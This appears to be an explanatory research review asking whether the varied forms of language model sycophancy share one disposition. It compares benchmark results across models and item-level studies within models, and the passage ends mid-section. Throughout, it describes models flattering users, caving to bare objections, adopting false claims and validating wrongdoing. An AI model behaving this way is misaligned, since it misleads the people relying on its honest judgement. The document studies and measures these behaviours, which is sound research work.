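# Whether the varieties of language model sycophancy reflect one underlying disposition

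## What are the forms of sycophancy, and what would count as one disposition behind them?

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. In everyday English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for personal gain. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) observes that recent research largely leaves out this motive and uses the word for a pattern in what models write. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that it called "overly flattering or agreeable".

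Researchers use "sycophancy" to describe quite different behaviours, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objects and overpraising a mediocre poem. Whether these behaviours have a common source inside the model matters in practice, because developers who assume they do may measure one, fix it, and believe they have dealt with the rest.

### The forms

A form of sycophancy is one kind of sycophantic behaviour, defined by what the model does and how researchers measure it.

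Opinion conformity means adopting the user's stated view on a question without an agreed answer. For example, a user writes that she has always thought rent control is a mistake and asks whether her city should adopt it, and the model advises against it. When another user calls rent control a matter of basic fairness and asks the same question, the model recommends it.

In-prompt deference usually concerns questions that have a correct answer. The user includes a claim in the question, and the model's first answer shifts towards that claim. For example, the model answers Canberra when asked plainly for the capital of Australia, but Sydney when the user first says "I think it's Sydney".

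Answer capitulation happens later in the conversation. For example, a model correctly names Jupiter as the planet with the shortest day. The user replies, "Really? That doesn't sound right to me," and the model apologises and switches to Saturn, although the user has offered no evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures deference and capitulation separately, because completing a question that contains a claim differs from defending an answer in conversation.

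Inflated feedback is a more favourable judgement of the user's work than its quality warrants. For example, a man shares a short story with a weak ending and mentions that it took him two years, and the model says it is ready for publication. When told that a stranger wrote the same story, the model lists its faults. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user or the user's contribution, and it can occur even when there is no work to judge. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that calls the user brilliant and agrees on 5. Praise and agreement occur together in this example, but they can occur separately, since the model could have praised the user and answered 6, or answered 5 without the praise.

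Validation means affirming a user's feelings, conduct or framing when this is unwarranted. For example, a user says he read his sister's diary because he was worried about her, and the model tells him that his worry shows how much he cares, without mentioning that the diary was private. Validation is part of a wider category called social sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in an encounter. Besides affirming the user, a model can protect face by hedging its advice or accepting a doubtful assumption in the user's question.

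*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, the model has shifted towards it, and the shift has damaged "epistemic integrity", which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of premises and appropriate correction. Agreement and warmth are therefore not sycophantic in themselves. Sympathy for someone in distress, for example, can meet the first two conditions without doing this damage.

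That test is fairly easy to apply to factual questions, where researchers can compare the model's answer with the one it gives when the user expresses no view. It is harder to apply to validation, because a model can be warm without giving up its judgement. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model can acknowledge the poem's appeal and still call it flawed. The researchers also had a language model rewrite human comments telling people that they had behaved badly, using a more receptive tone. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy. Those measures therefore partly capture courtesy, which could account for a correlation between validation and another form of sycophancy.

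### Which forms researchers have studied

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them along two dimensions. The first is the referent, or what the model responds to, which is either the user's position (verifiable or subjective) or the user as a person (their traits or emotions). The second is whether the model expresses the behaviour explicitly, as in open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. The table places the forms in the resulting eight cells and gives the number of papers in each. A paper may count in several cells.

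| | Verifiable position | Subjective position | Traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | In-prompt deference; answer capitulation (44) | Opinion conformity (30) | Inflated feedback; sycophantic praise (12) | Validation of feelings (11) |
| Implicit | Leaving a false premise uncorrected (11) | Selective evidence; accepting the user's framing (16) | Deferential tone; lowered standards (1) | Comfort in place of criticism (5) |

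Forty-four papers deal with explicit agreement with verifiable errors, while only one deals with implicit deference to a user's traits. That paper, by Du and colleagues (2025), is a conceptual typology that covers all eight cells of the table and is not tied to any test. So when someone reports that "sycophancy" correlates with something, or that a method reduces it, the finding is probably about explicit agreement with verifiable errors.

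Experts also disagree about where the boundary lies. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct position after pushback averaged 2.13, while language that conveys deference averaged only 0.21. The averages were stable, but individual experts differed widely. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect consistency between experts.

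### How developers train a model

Most chat models go through a similar sequence of training, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes as a quasi-standard. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts paired with desired responses. Preference optimisation usually follows. People or automated judges compare responses to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate preference model to predict those choices, then reward the language model for responses that the preference model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO)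 trains the language model on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate preference model.

Sycophancy could enter at any of these points. Pretraining text is full of people deferring to one another, SFT examples may contain obliging replies, and judges may like it when a model agrees with them. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts held preference learning primarily responsible, but Yang and colleagues dispute that view.

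### Four meanings of "one disposition"

An underlying disposition is a single property of a model that helps cause several forms of sycophancy and makes them vary together. People who argue for or against one often have only part of this definition in mind. The question involves at least four claims, each of which can be true while the others are false.

The forms might vary together across models, so that models which capitulate more than others also flatter more. This could happen even if each form had its own training data and perhaps its own mechanism. For example, staff at one company might want an agreeable chatbot and write one set of training examples full of compliments and another full of gracious concessions, while staff at a second company reject both kinds of examples. Tests of a dozen models from each company would then show a strong correlation between praise and capitulation,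 even though the questions that draw concessions from any one model need not be those that draw compliments.

A different claim is that, within a single model, the prompts that bring out more of one form of sycophancy also bring out more of another. Averages across prompts cannot show this. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) distinguish how much a model yields on average from its "item map", the record of how much it yields on each item. In one item, someone describes baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers insert the verdict "wrong" as the model's first answer and then have the user call the act acceptable. In Hermes-3, an openly released model, the user's opinion raised the probability of a reversal from 0.12 to 0.94. Another model can have an average similar to that of Hermes-3 but yield on quite different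 items.

Forms of sycophancy can also vary together across prompts without any common pull towards the user, because much depends on firmness, or how strongly a model favours its own answer before any pressure. Yao and colleagues measure firmness as the difference in log-probability between the model's answer and the answer the user suggests. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, its answer leads by ln 8, or about 2.1. With probabilities of 50% and 30%, the lead is about 0.5. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 1 would put the user's answer ahead in the second case but not the first. Models tend to have smaller leads on hard questions, so hints and objections may both succeed there, even if unrelated processes handle the two. Training could still set the general level of each form independently, which would leave no correlation across models.

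Several forms of sycophancy share internal machinery if the same components of the model's computation help produce them. Researchers look for shared machinery using an activation direction, a direction in the model's internal numerical state along which examples with and without a behaviour differ. They can also steer the model by adding or subtracting that direction while it runs, then observe what changes. Two forms can share a component without occurring together. Suppose pretraining builds a component that represents what the user hopes to hear. One developer's supervised fine-tuning later connects it to factual answers, while another's preference optimisation connects it to feedback on written work. Both models have the component, but the first mostly capitulates and the second mostly flatters. Even in a model with both connections, a factual question may activate one and a poem the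 other, so that no prompt increases both forms together.

Similar outputs do not establish similar internal machinery, either. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave a Gemma-2 model 948 situations with instructions to play a warm, an approval-seeking or a conflict-avoiding character. A judge that saw only the text identified the character 57.8% of the time. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal state, separated the characters perfectly from layer 14 onward. This result is less striking because the model had different instructions to encode for each character. Probes still reached 96.7% when the pressure came from the situation alone, but they may have been detecting the type of situation. The three characters also shared a dominant direction, so the results are compatible with some shared machinery alongside the separate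 parts.

The remaining claim is that one feature of training makes several forms of sycophancy more common. Judges who like pleasant replies might reward both concessions and compliments, which would teach a model to produce both. The model could still learn these as separate habits that respond to different prompts. If one developer then trains its model on facts until the concessions disappear, and another filters out the compliments, the two forms can stop correlating across models even though they had the same original cause.

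No single finding would therefore show that one disposition underlies the forms of sycophancy. The forms might vary together because models differ in firmness or reflect their companies' preferences. A shared cause in training would explain how a model developed these behaviors, but that cause could have produced either one relevant property or five.

### A cause or a label

"Sycophancy" could name a single disposition that produces several behaviors, or it could only be a summary of those behaviors. Influenza is an example of the first kind. It causes fever, cough and aching limbs, so the symptoms tend to occur together, and a drug that clears the infection relieves all three. A cost-of-living index is an example of the second. It combines the costs of rent, food and fuel, among other things, but does not produce any of them, so if fuel gets cheaper, the index falls and the rent stays the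 same. An average score over several sycophancy tests would look the same in either case.

If one disposition causes the forms of sycophancy, they should correlate even after researchers control for firmness, courtesy and other shared influences, and an intervention on the disposition should change all of them, though not necessarily equally. If "sycophancy" is only a label, the correlations can take any value, and there is no general reason to expect an intervention aimed at one form to change another. Vennemeyer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to steering, arguing that disturbing one direction should affect every form if they share a single mechanism, but only the targeted form if their mechanisms are separate.

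Whether training against one form of sycophancy transfers to the others does not settle whether they share a cause. If a developer teaches a model to repeat its first answer whenever a user writes "are you sure?" and its feedback stays as inflated as before, the training may have suppressed one symptom and left a common cause in place. Conversely, training that makes a model blunter in general could lower every sycophancy score without changing anything specific to sycophancy.

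A middle position is that sycophancy is a common tendency with separate parts. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbots' behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. These groups had correlations between 0.27 and 0.62 in one study, and there was evidence of a general factor behind them. But the chatbots had been instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Instructing a model to agree and flatter will make the two behaviours correlate, whatever the model is like without the instruction. The ratings also measure readers' perceptions. After their own experts' ratings failed to fit a stable factor structure, Ye and colleagues described their taxonomy as a "behavioral classification system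 rather than a psychometric model", meaning that it sorts behaviours without explaining what produces them.

### Reasons to expect one disposition, or several

All the forms of sycophancy please the user, which is one reason to think they share a disposition. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They found that five AI assistants gave biased feedback, shifted answers towards the user's beliefs, abandoned their own answers and repeated users' mistakes, and concluded that sycophancy is "a general behavior of AI assistants". They also found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. If training rewards responses that please people, a general habit of working out what the user wants and supplying it would earn that reward in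 every setting.

Cheng and colleagues also argue on conceptual grounds that the older, factual forms are special cases of protecting face, because telling people they are wrong threatens their image as knowledgeable. Human ingratiation similarly takes several forms, and *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) lists flattery, opinion conformity and changes in self-presentation as common tactics. The analogy is suggestive, but it assumes that one motive lies behind the different forms, which is the point in dispute. A human flatterer has a motive before choosing a tactic, whereas the forms in a model may have only their effect on the user in common. Nor does a definition broad enough to include every form show that they share a disposition.

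Sycophancy seems likely to be more than one thing because avoiding each form takes a different judgement. To resist a false claim in a question, a model has to know the fact and decide how much weight to give the user's opinion. That opinion is sometimes real evidence, so Atwell and colleagues compare a model's response to it with its response to the same opinion from a third party. To resist an objection, the model has to notice that it contains no new argument. Honest feedback on a story requires some ability to tell a good story from a bad one, and advice about the diary requires a view of what brothers owe their sisters. A model could be equally eager to please in all these cases, yet good at avoiding one form of sycophancy and poor at avoiding another.

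A model with greater general ability may recall more facts, interpret fiction better and identify more excuses, and so do better on every test without having a weaker tendency to please users. Correlations between forms across models of very different ability would therefore be weak evidence of a shared disposition, but such correlations may not exist. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual rebuttals and the least on a test of social sycophancy.

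## Are models that show more of one form also higher on the others?

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from the Claude, GPT and LLaMA families on four tasks, which covered forms of sycophancy such as biased feedback and repeating a user's mistakes. All five assistants were sycophantic on all four tasks, so they called sycophancy a general behaviour.

That result does not show that the forms are correlated. Suppose five assistants give in to objections on 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of questions, and overpraise poor work 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20% of the time, respectively. All of them show both forms, but the one that gives in most overpraises least, and the correlation is −1. Finding no correlation would not rule out a single disposition either. If developers had trained all five in much the same way, the disposition might be equally strong in each, and there would be almost no differences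 between models to correlate.

Testing whether the forms correlate across models requires separate scores for several forms on the same set of models, and few studies provide them.

### Four tests with little in common

*Syco-bench*, a benchmark by Duffy, was built for this kind of comparison. Its Picking Sides test measures how far a model sides with the user in an argument with a friend. Mirroring measures opinion conformity, or how much the model's position depends on the one the user takes. Attribution Bias, which is similar to inflated feedback, measures how much more the model favours an idea when it is the user's than when it is someone else's. Delusion Acceptance measures how far the model plays along with delusional statements. Duffy ran each model with and without the system prompt from its provider's web interface. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer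 places before every conversation.

Models differed substantially on each test, but the relationships between tests were "generally weak". *PARROT*, by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, reports correlations below 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, models' scores on one test account for only 9% of the variation in their scores on another.

Duffy offers two explanations. Each test may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or some of the tests may not measure what people mean by sycophancy at all. The second explanation is plausible for Delusion Acceptance. A model could play along because it thinks the statement is fiction, or push back because its developer trained it specifically to respond to signs of mental illness, and neither has much to do with pleasing the user. Telling the explanations apart would require at least two tests of each form, and *Syco-bench* has only one. If two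 tests of opinion conformity correlated with each other but not with a test of feedback, the forms would really be separate.

It also leaves out answer capitulation, in-prompt deference and sycophantic praise. The weak correlations therefore apply only to opinions, loyalty and delusions, and don't show whether a model that drops correct answers also flatters.

### The two Geminis

The reversal in Gemini's ranking that Ye and colleagues point to does compare a factual form with social ones.

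The factual benchmark is *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025). A model answers mathematics problems and medical questions, and a user then objects. In a "preemptive" version, the user objects before the model has answered. The objections have four strengths, from a bare "I think you are wrong" to one with an invented citation. Once a model had given way, it kept doing so in 78.5% of cases.

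*SycEval* reports an overall sycophancy rate of 58.19% across three models, with Gemini highest at 62.47%, ChatGPT lowest at 56.71% and Claude in between. The spread is narrow, and the overall rate is an odd basis for ranking models because about three quarters of the "sycophancy" consisted of accepting a correction. The models moved to a correct answer in 43.52% of cases and to a wrong one in only 14.66%. A model that makes more mistakes at the start has more to correct, so it could score higher without being any more likely to abandon a right answer.

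The social benchmark comes from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which scored eleven models on validation, on indirectness (hedging where clear guidance is possible) and on framing (accepting the assumptions in the user's account). A GPT-4o judge labelled each response, and the researchers subtracted the human rate of each behaviour from the model's rate. The prompts included 3,027 requests for general advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all 2,000 posts, readers had decided that the poster had behaved badly. On general advice, models validated the user in 72% of responses and humans in 22%.

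On the posts about bad behaviour, Gemini validated the writer about as often as humans did and accepted the writer's framing 21 percentage points less often. GPT-4o validated the writer 76 points more often than humans did. But on general advice, Gemini's validation rate was 52 points above the human rate, slightly more than the eleven-model average of 50.

The two studies also tested different models, Gemini 1.5 Pro in *SycEval* and Gemini 1.5 Flash in *ELEPHANT*. Closely related models can behave very differently. When Çelebi and colleagues gave models false claims from supposed experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted 17% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite adopted 51%. Cheng and colleagues also rely on other comparisons with the same weakness, such as comparing an earlier study's low factual scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own high social scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They conclude that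 types of sycophancy are "not straightforwardly correlated". That may well be right, but a reversal between two different Gemini models is poor evidence for it.

### The forms of social sycophancy in eleven models

Comparing scores within *ELEPHANT* is more informative, because it tested the same models on every measure. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the published scores. A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two measures, and is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the two are unrelated. For the last column, *ELEPHANT* presented 1,591 conflicts once from each side and counted a form of sycophancy only where the model showed it to both parties.

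| Forms compared | General advice | Writer at fault | Both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation and indirectness | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Validation and framing | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Indirectness and framing | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

All nine rank correlations are positive, averaging 0.44, but they vary widely. On general advice, models that hedge more nearly always accept the user's framing more too, but when the writer is at fault, hedging and accepting the framing are unrelated. With eleven models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, so most of these correlations are weak evidence on their own.

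Unlike *Syco-bench*, *ELEPHANT* also measures the same form several times. The models rank in nearly the same order on the posts where the writer is at fault as on the two-sided conflicts, with rank correlations of 0.80 for validation, 0.92 for indirectness and 0.87 for framing. These are much higher than most of the correlations between different forms, so Duffy's second explanation, that the tests are poor, does not fit here. Each form is a fairly stable characteristic of a model, at least in moral conflicts, and the models rank differently on different forms.

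The correlation for validation, however, falls to 0.22 between general advice and the posts where the writer is at fault. Qwen2.5-7B was the least validating model on general advice but the second most validating on those posts. Even validation may therefore be more than one characteristic.

Cheng and colleagues also score what they call moral sycophancy. The model reads both sides of a conflict and gives only a verdict on each, and it counts as sycophantic if it clears both parties. On average, the models did so in 48% of conflicts. Since the response is a fixed verdict, no judge has to interpret its tone. The rank correlations between this score and the three forms, on general advice and on posts where the writer is at fault, range from 0.19 to 0.46 and average 0.32. This is weak evidence of a common element, but it is the best in *ELEPHANT* that does not depend on how the judge reads warmth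 or politeness.

### Factual deference beside social sycophancy

None of this relates the social forms to the factual ones, but *PARROT* allows a rough comparison. Çelebi and colleagues gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions. They asked each question plainly, then again with a user who claimed to be an expert (an experienced physician, for example, on a medical question) and said that a wrong option was correct. The "follow rate" is the share of questions on which the model chose the option the user had named, so it measures in-prompt deference. Four models appear in both studies, though perhaps not always in the same version.

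| Model | Follow rate (Çelebi and colleagues) | Excess validation on general advice (Cheng and colleagues) | Clears both sides of a conflict (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4% | 44 points | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 56 points | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 51 points | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 29 points | 62% |

Qwen follows false claims more than four times as often as GPT-4o but shows about half as much excess validation. Ranking the models by their verdicts on conflicts gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they follow false claims. These results may suggest that yielding on facts goes with yielding on moral verdicts and that comforting people is separate, but four models are too few to establish this, since two unrelated rankings of four models would match perfectly once in 24 times by chance.

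When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy, and Ye and colleagues contrast this with the model's results on *ELEPHANT*. GPT-5 had the lowest follow rate of the 22 models in *PARROT* and the lowest indirectness on general advice of the eleven in *ELEPHANT*. But when Cheng and colleagues gave models bare statements that rested on doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", GPT-5 left the assumption unchallenged more often than any other model. A developer could truthfully report a large improvement in follow rate while users saw no improvement in how often the model challenged their assumptions.

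### Forced choices, praise and flattery

*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2025) appears to report separate scores for different forms of sycophancy in twelve models. Each model reads a user's message and two replies, one principled and one sycophantic, and chooses the better reply. The researchers then sort its wrong choices into four types, including "emotional framing" and "hedged sycophancy", and conclude that sycophancy is made up of stable sub-biases.

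*Beacon* has too little data to show whether models with more of one form of sycophancy also have more of the others. The comparison used 75 items, and GPT-4o was right on 93.33% of them, so its 20% share of emotional framing is one of five errors. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so a model with a larger share of one type must have a smaller share of the others, whatever its dispositions. Some of the worst overall scores, including 0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, mainly reflect replies in the wrong format. *Beacon* does suggest that recognising sycophancy and avoiding it are different abilities. GPT-4o chose the principled reply on 70 of the 75 items, but the same family of model produced some of the most validating responses in *ELEPHANT*.

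*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) scores more recent models on excessive praise. It estimates how much praise a response contains and subtracts the amount the user deserves, given the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. For example, warm praise for simple arithmetic suits a five-year-old but is excessive for an engineer. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

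These rates depend heavily on the subject. Claude overpraised in 41.9% of responses to users' moral reasoning and in 0.3% of those about chemistry. The rates also depend on small features of the prompt. Claude overpraised more often than GPT-5.4 when the user only made a contribution (10.0% against 7.1%), but less often when the user added "What do you think?" (13.9% against 15.2%). The gap between these two models and the other two is much larger and remains with either prompt.

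Vennemeyer and colleagues believe that praise and social sycophancy measure "the same underlying tendency to flatter and affirm users", and that the main difference is how explicit the flattery is. Elsewhere they present sycophantic praise as an alignment failure separate from social sycophancy. The two statements are compatible if one tendency can produce several behaviours, but they do not test whether models that praise more also validate more. Their closest evidence is a rank correlation of 0.44, across individual responses, between social sycophancy scores and the researchers' own judgements of excessive praise. Those responses came from chemistry, where excessive praise is rare, and moral reasoning, where it is common. If validation follows the same pattern, the difference between subjects would produce a correlation even if praise and validation were unrelated within each subject.

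In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models on 350 prompts in seven categories and scored the responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy. Without protective instructions, responses to flattery prompts, which demand praise of the user's intellect or abilities, averaged 3.27, compared with 1.98 for false claims backed by authority and 1.72 for unethical proposals. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the flattery prompts, at 4.15.

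Keough plots the category scores of three models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more sycophantic than the other two in six of the seven categories. The exception is authority pressure, the category nearest to in-prompt deference. This pattern is weak evidence of a general rise in sycophancy, because Keough chose the three models for having the lowest, middle and highest overall averages, and the model with the highest average is bound to be highest in most categories. The order of the models also changes a little by form. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the least sycophantic overall, but two other models resisted demands for praise better.

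### Whether noise could hide a strong correlation

Studies with few models give very imprecise correlations. If ten models show a correlation of 0.30 between two forms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be moderately negative or strongly positive.

Measurement error is a separate problem that pushes correlations towards zero. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.6, which is fairly strong, and both tests have a reliability of 0.5, the expected figure is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.30. This is similar to one of the weak correlations in *Syco-bench*.

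A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for some of these tests. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), which uses three parts of *Syco-bench*, explains that the Mirroring score is a difference between two scores, and Attribution Bias likewise compares the model's treatment of two people. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what they reliably share and leaves the errors of both. For instance, if two scores are equally variable, each has a reliability of 0.8 and they correlate at 0.6, the reliability of their difference is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

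Random variation in the responses does not explain the low correlations in *ELEPHANT*. Its scores have margins of error below four percentage points because it uses thousands of prompts. Among the scores compared in the table above, models differ least on framing in general advice, and even there the margins imply a reliability of about 0.9. Correcting for this unreliability would raise the average correlation from 0.44 to at most about 0.49. The small number of models and the judge remain problems.

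A test can also be precise and still measure something besides sycophancy. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found two such faults in *SycEval*. One is that, at the two weakest strengths, objections made before the model's answer (early) name an alternative answer, but those made afterwards (late) do not. *SycEval* attributed the higher rate for early objections to timing. Gupta and colleagues tested late objections that also named an answer, in five combinations of model and task. Naming an answer raised the share of responses that matched the user's claim by between 14.1 and nearly 50 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, models gave way less to the early ones in three of the five combinations.

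The other fault matters more for ranking models. *SycEval* puts its instruction to answer concisely inside the objection. Gupta and colleagues ran multiple-choice tests with a similar instruction and found that moving it into the original question raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 items. The effects were smaller in *SycEval*'s own free-form procedure, where caving fell by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and barely changed in Qwen3-4B. But moving the instruction still shifted these two models relative to each other by almost six points, about the same as the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT in the original results. Because Gupta and colleagues tested small open models, it is unknown whether the original ranking would change. That ranking is too uncertain to be strong evidence on whether the dispositions are separate.

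### What could create a correlation

Using the same judge to score different forms of sycophancy can make unrelated forms look connected. If a GPT-4o judge counts a gentle tone as both validation and indirectness, gentle models will score high on both. Cheng and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found at least 83% agreement for each form. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because the remaining errors may all go in one direction. In Keough's audit, sycophancy and untruthfulness have a rank correlation of 0.40, but one Gemini judge assigned both scores in a single call, so Keough treats the result as co-occurrence within one evaluator. That judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models tested, and it received the lowest sycophancy score when Keough pooled the results with and without protective instructions.

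General capability is a more serious candidate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an average correlation of 0.82 between eight tests of ability in language models, with all 28 pairs positive. Krakauer points out that early models do badly on every test and later models do well on every test, so any two tests will correlate when the sample covers several years. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* are similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 tests and 0.68 between tests from different fields. The correlations between forms of sycophancy are not this large, although they should be if every form were just another failure that better models avoid.

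Capability is strongly related to one form, in-prompt deference. Across the 22 models in *PARROT*, the rank correlation between accuracy on the plain questions and the follow rate is −0.85. More accurate models yield less often, as one would expect if firmness explains much of this deference. Opinion conformity has shown the opposite trend. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts early work by Perez and colleagues, which found larger models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Cheng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between social sycophancy and size within the Mistral or Llama families.

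Differences in capability can therefore mask a common disposition as well as create the appearance of one. A correlation of −0.85 between capability and in-prompt deference would mean that capability accounts for about 72% of the variation in that deference. If capability also has no effect on validation, the two forms could not correlate above about 0.53, even if a single disposition explained all the remaining variation in both. A raw correlation of 0.3 would then be more than half the possible maximum. To see how much the forms share, researchers would have to compare models of similar capability or adjust for it. Yang and colleagues run *SycEval*, an opinion test and *ELEPHANT* on the same models, though their purpose is to follow the scores through training.

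## Within one model, do the forms rise and fall together from prompt to prompt?

Suppose that, on the same 100 questions, a model drops its answer on 30 when a user objects and follows the user's view on 30 when the user states one. The two sets of 30 could be identical or have no question in common. If the two forms were unrelated, the sets would share about nine questions, because 30% of 30 is 9. A much larger overlap would mean some questions make the model more susceptible to both kinds of pressure. Comparisons between models use only the averages, which would be 30% regardless of the overlap.

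### Measuring yielding one question at a time

Huang and Cai provide the most detailed evidence of this kind. They tested 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from 30 lineages, each a series of checkpoints leading to one released model. Every checkpoint judged 240 short first-person moral accounts, and a few dozen also judged 240 factual claims, half of them true.

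The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable" for each account, so that every checkpoint started from the same answers. The user then stated an opinion, made a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", or said something neutral. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would give each verdict when asked again.

They calculate two measures from these probabilities. Deference is how far the second verdict follows the opinion that the user states, with the planted verdict held fixed. Capitulation is how much more often the model abandons the planted verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark. The account of the peanut cookies baked for a friend with an allergy shows how they work. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of "wrong" as its second verdict:

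| Planted verdict | User says "wrong" | Neutral remark | User says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Acceptable | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In both rows, changing the user's opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong" raises the probability by 0.6. Huang and Cai halve this difference, so deference is 0.3 on a scale with a maximum of 0.5. In the first row, the model abandons "wrong" with a probability of 0.2 after the neutral remark and 0.7 after the opposing opinion, an increase of 0.5. The second row gives the same increase, so capitulation is 0.5.

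The real figures for this account differ sharply between two models built on Llama-3.1 8B. The opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal by 0.82 in Hermes-3 but by only 0.11, from 0.49 to 0.60, in Meta's own Instruct model. Bare challenges had less effect than the opinion in Hermes-3, raising the probability by 0.22 on average, about a quarter as much. Huang and Cai chose this account because the two models differ so much on it, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

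### Similar averages, different weak points

Huang and Cai draw their item maps in log-odds because a push of the same strength changes a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a reversal probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises one of 0.05 only to about 0.13. On the probability scale, the item that started at 0.05 would wrongly look less sensitive.

Meta's Instruct model and Hermes-3 had similar average capitulation on the factual claims, 0.37 and 0.31. Huang and Cai test whether related models yield on the same items by predicting one model's pressure map from another's. Because some items are unstable even without pressure, they first predict from the source model's answers without pressure, then measure how much of the remaining error its pressure map removes. For these two models on the factual claims, the best pressure map from a sibling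 (a model trained from the same base by another route) removed only 4% and 8% of the remaining error.

The clearest example is Tülu-3 8B, another model trained from Llama-3.1 8B. When the user stated an opinion, using the model's own checkpoint after preference optimisation to predict which moral accounts the released model would yield on removed 85% of the remaining error. Using the best-predicting sibling model removed 19%, and using the base model removed 3%. For bare challenges, the preference-stage checkpoint removed 73% and the sibling 1%. So a list of questions that one model yields on may be of little use for testing a closely related model.

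The siblings may have the same disposition but be unsure about different accounts. The calculation adjusts for the source model's unpressured answers but not the target's, and a released model's unpressured answers typically explain about 74% of its opinion map. Two models equally inclined to side with the user could therefore yield on different items because they are firm on different ones. Isolating the disposition requires comparing two kinds of yielding within the same model.

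### Do opinions and challenges work on the same items?

Across 36 readings of released models on the moral accounts, the opinion map and the challenge map had a median correlation of 0.59, so a model that gave way to an opinion on an account usually gave way to a bare challenge on it too. After Huang and Cai removed the variation that the model's unpressured answers could explain, the median fell to 0.32, with a range from −0.03 to 0.57. At 0.32, one map accounts for about 10% of the remaining variation in the other, compared with 35% of the original variation at 0.59.

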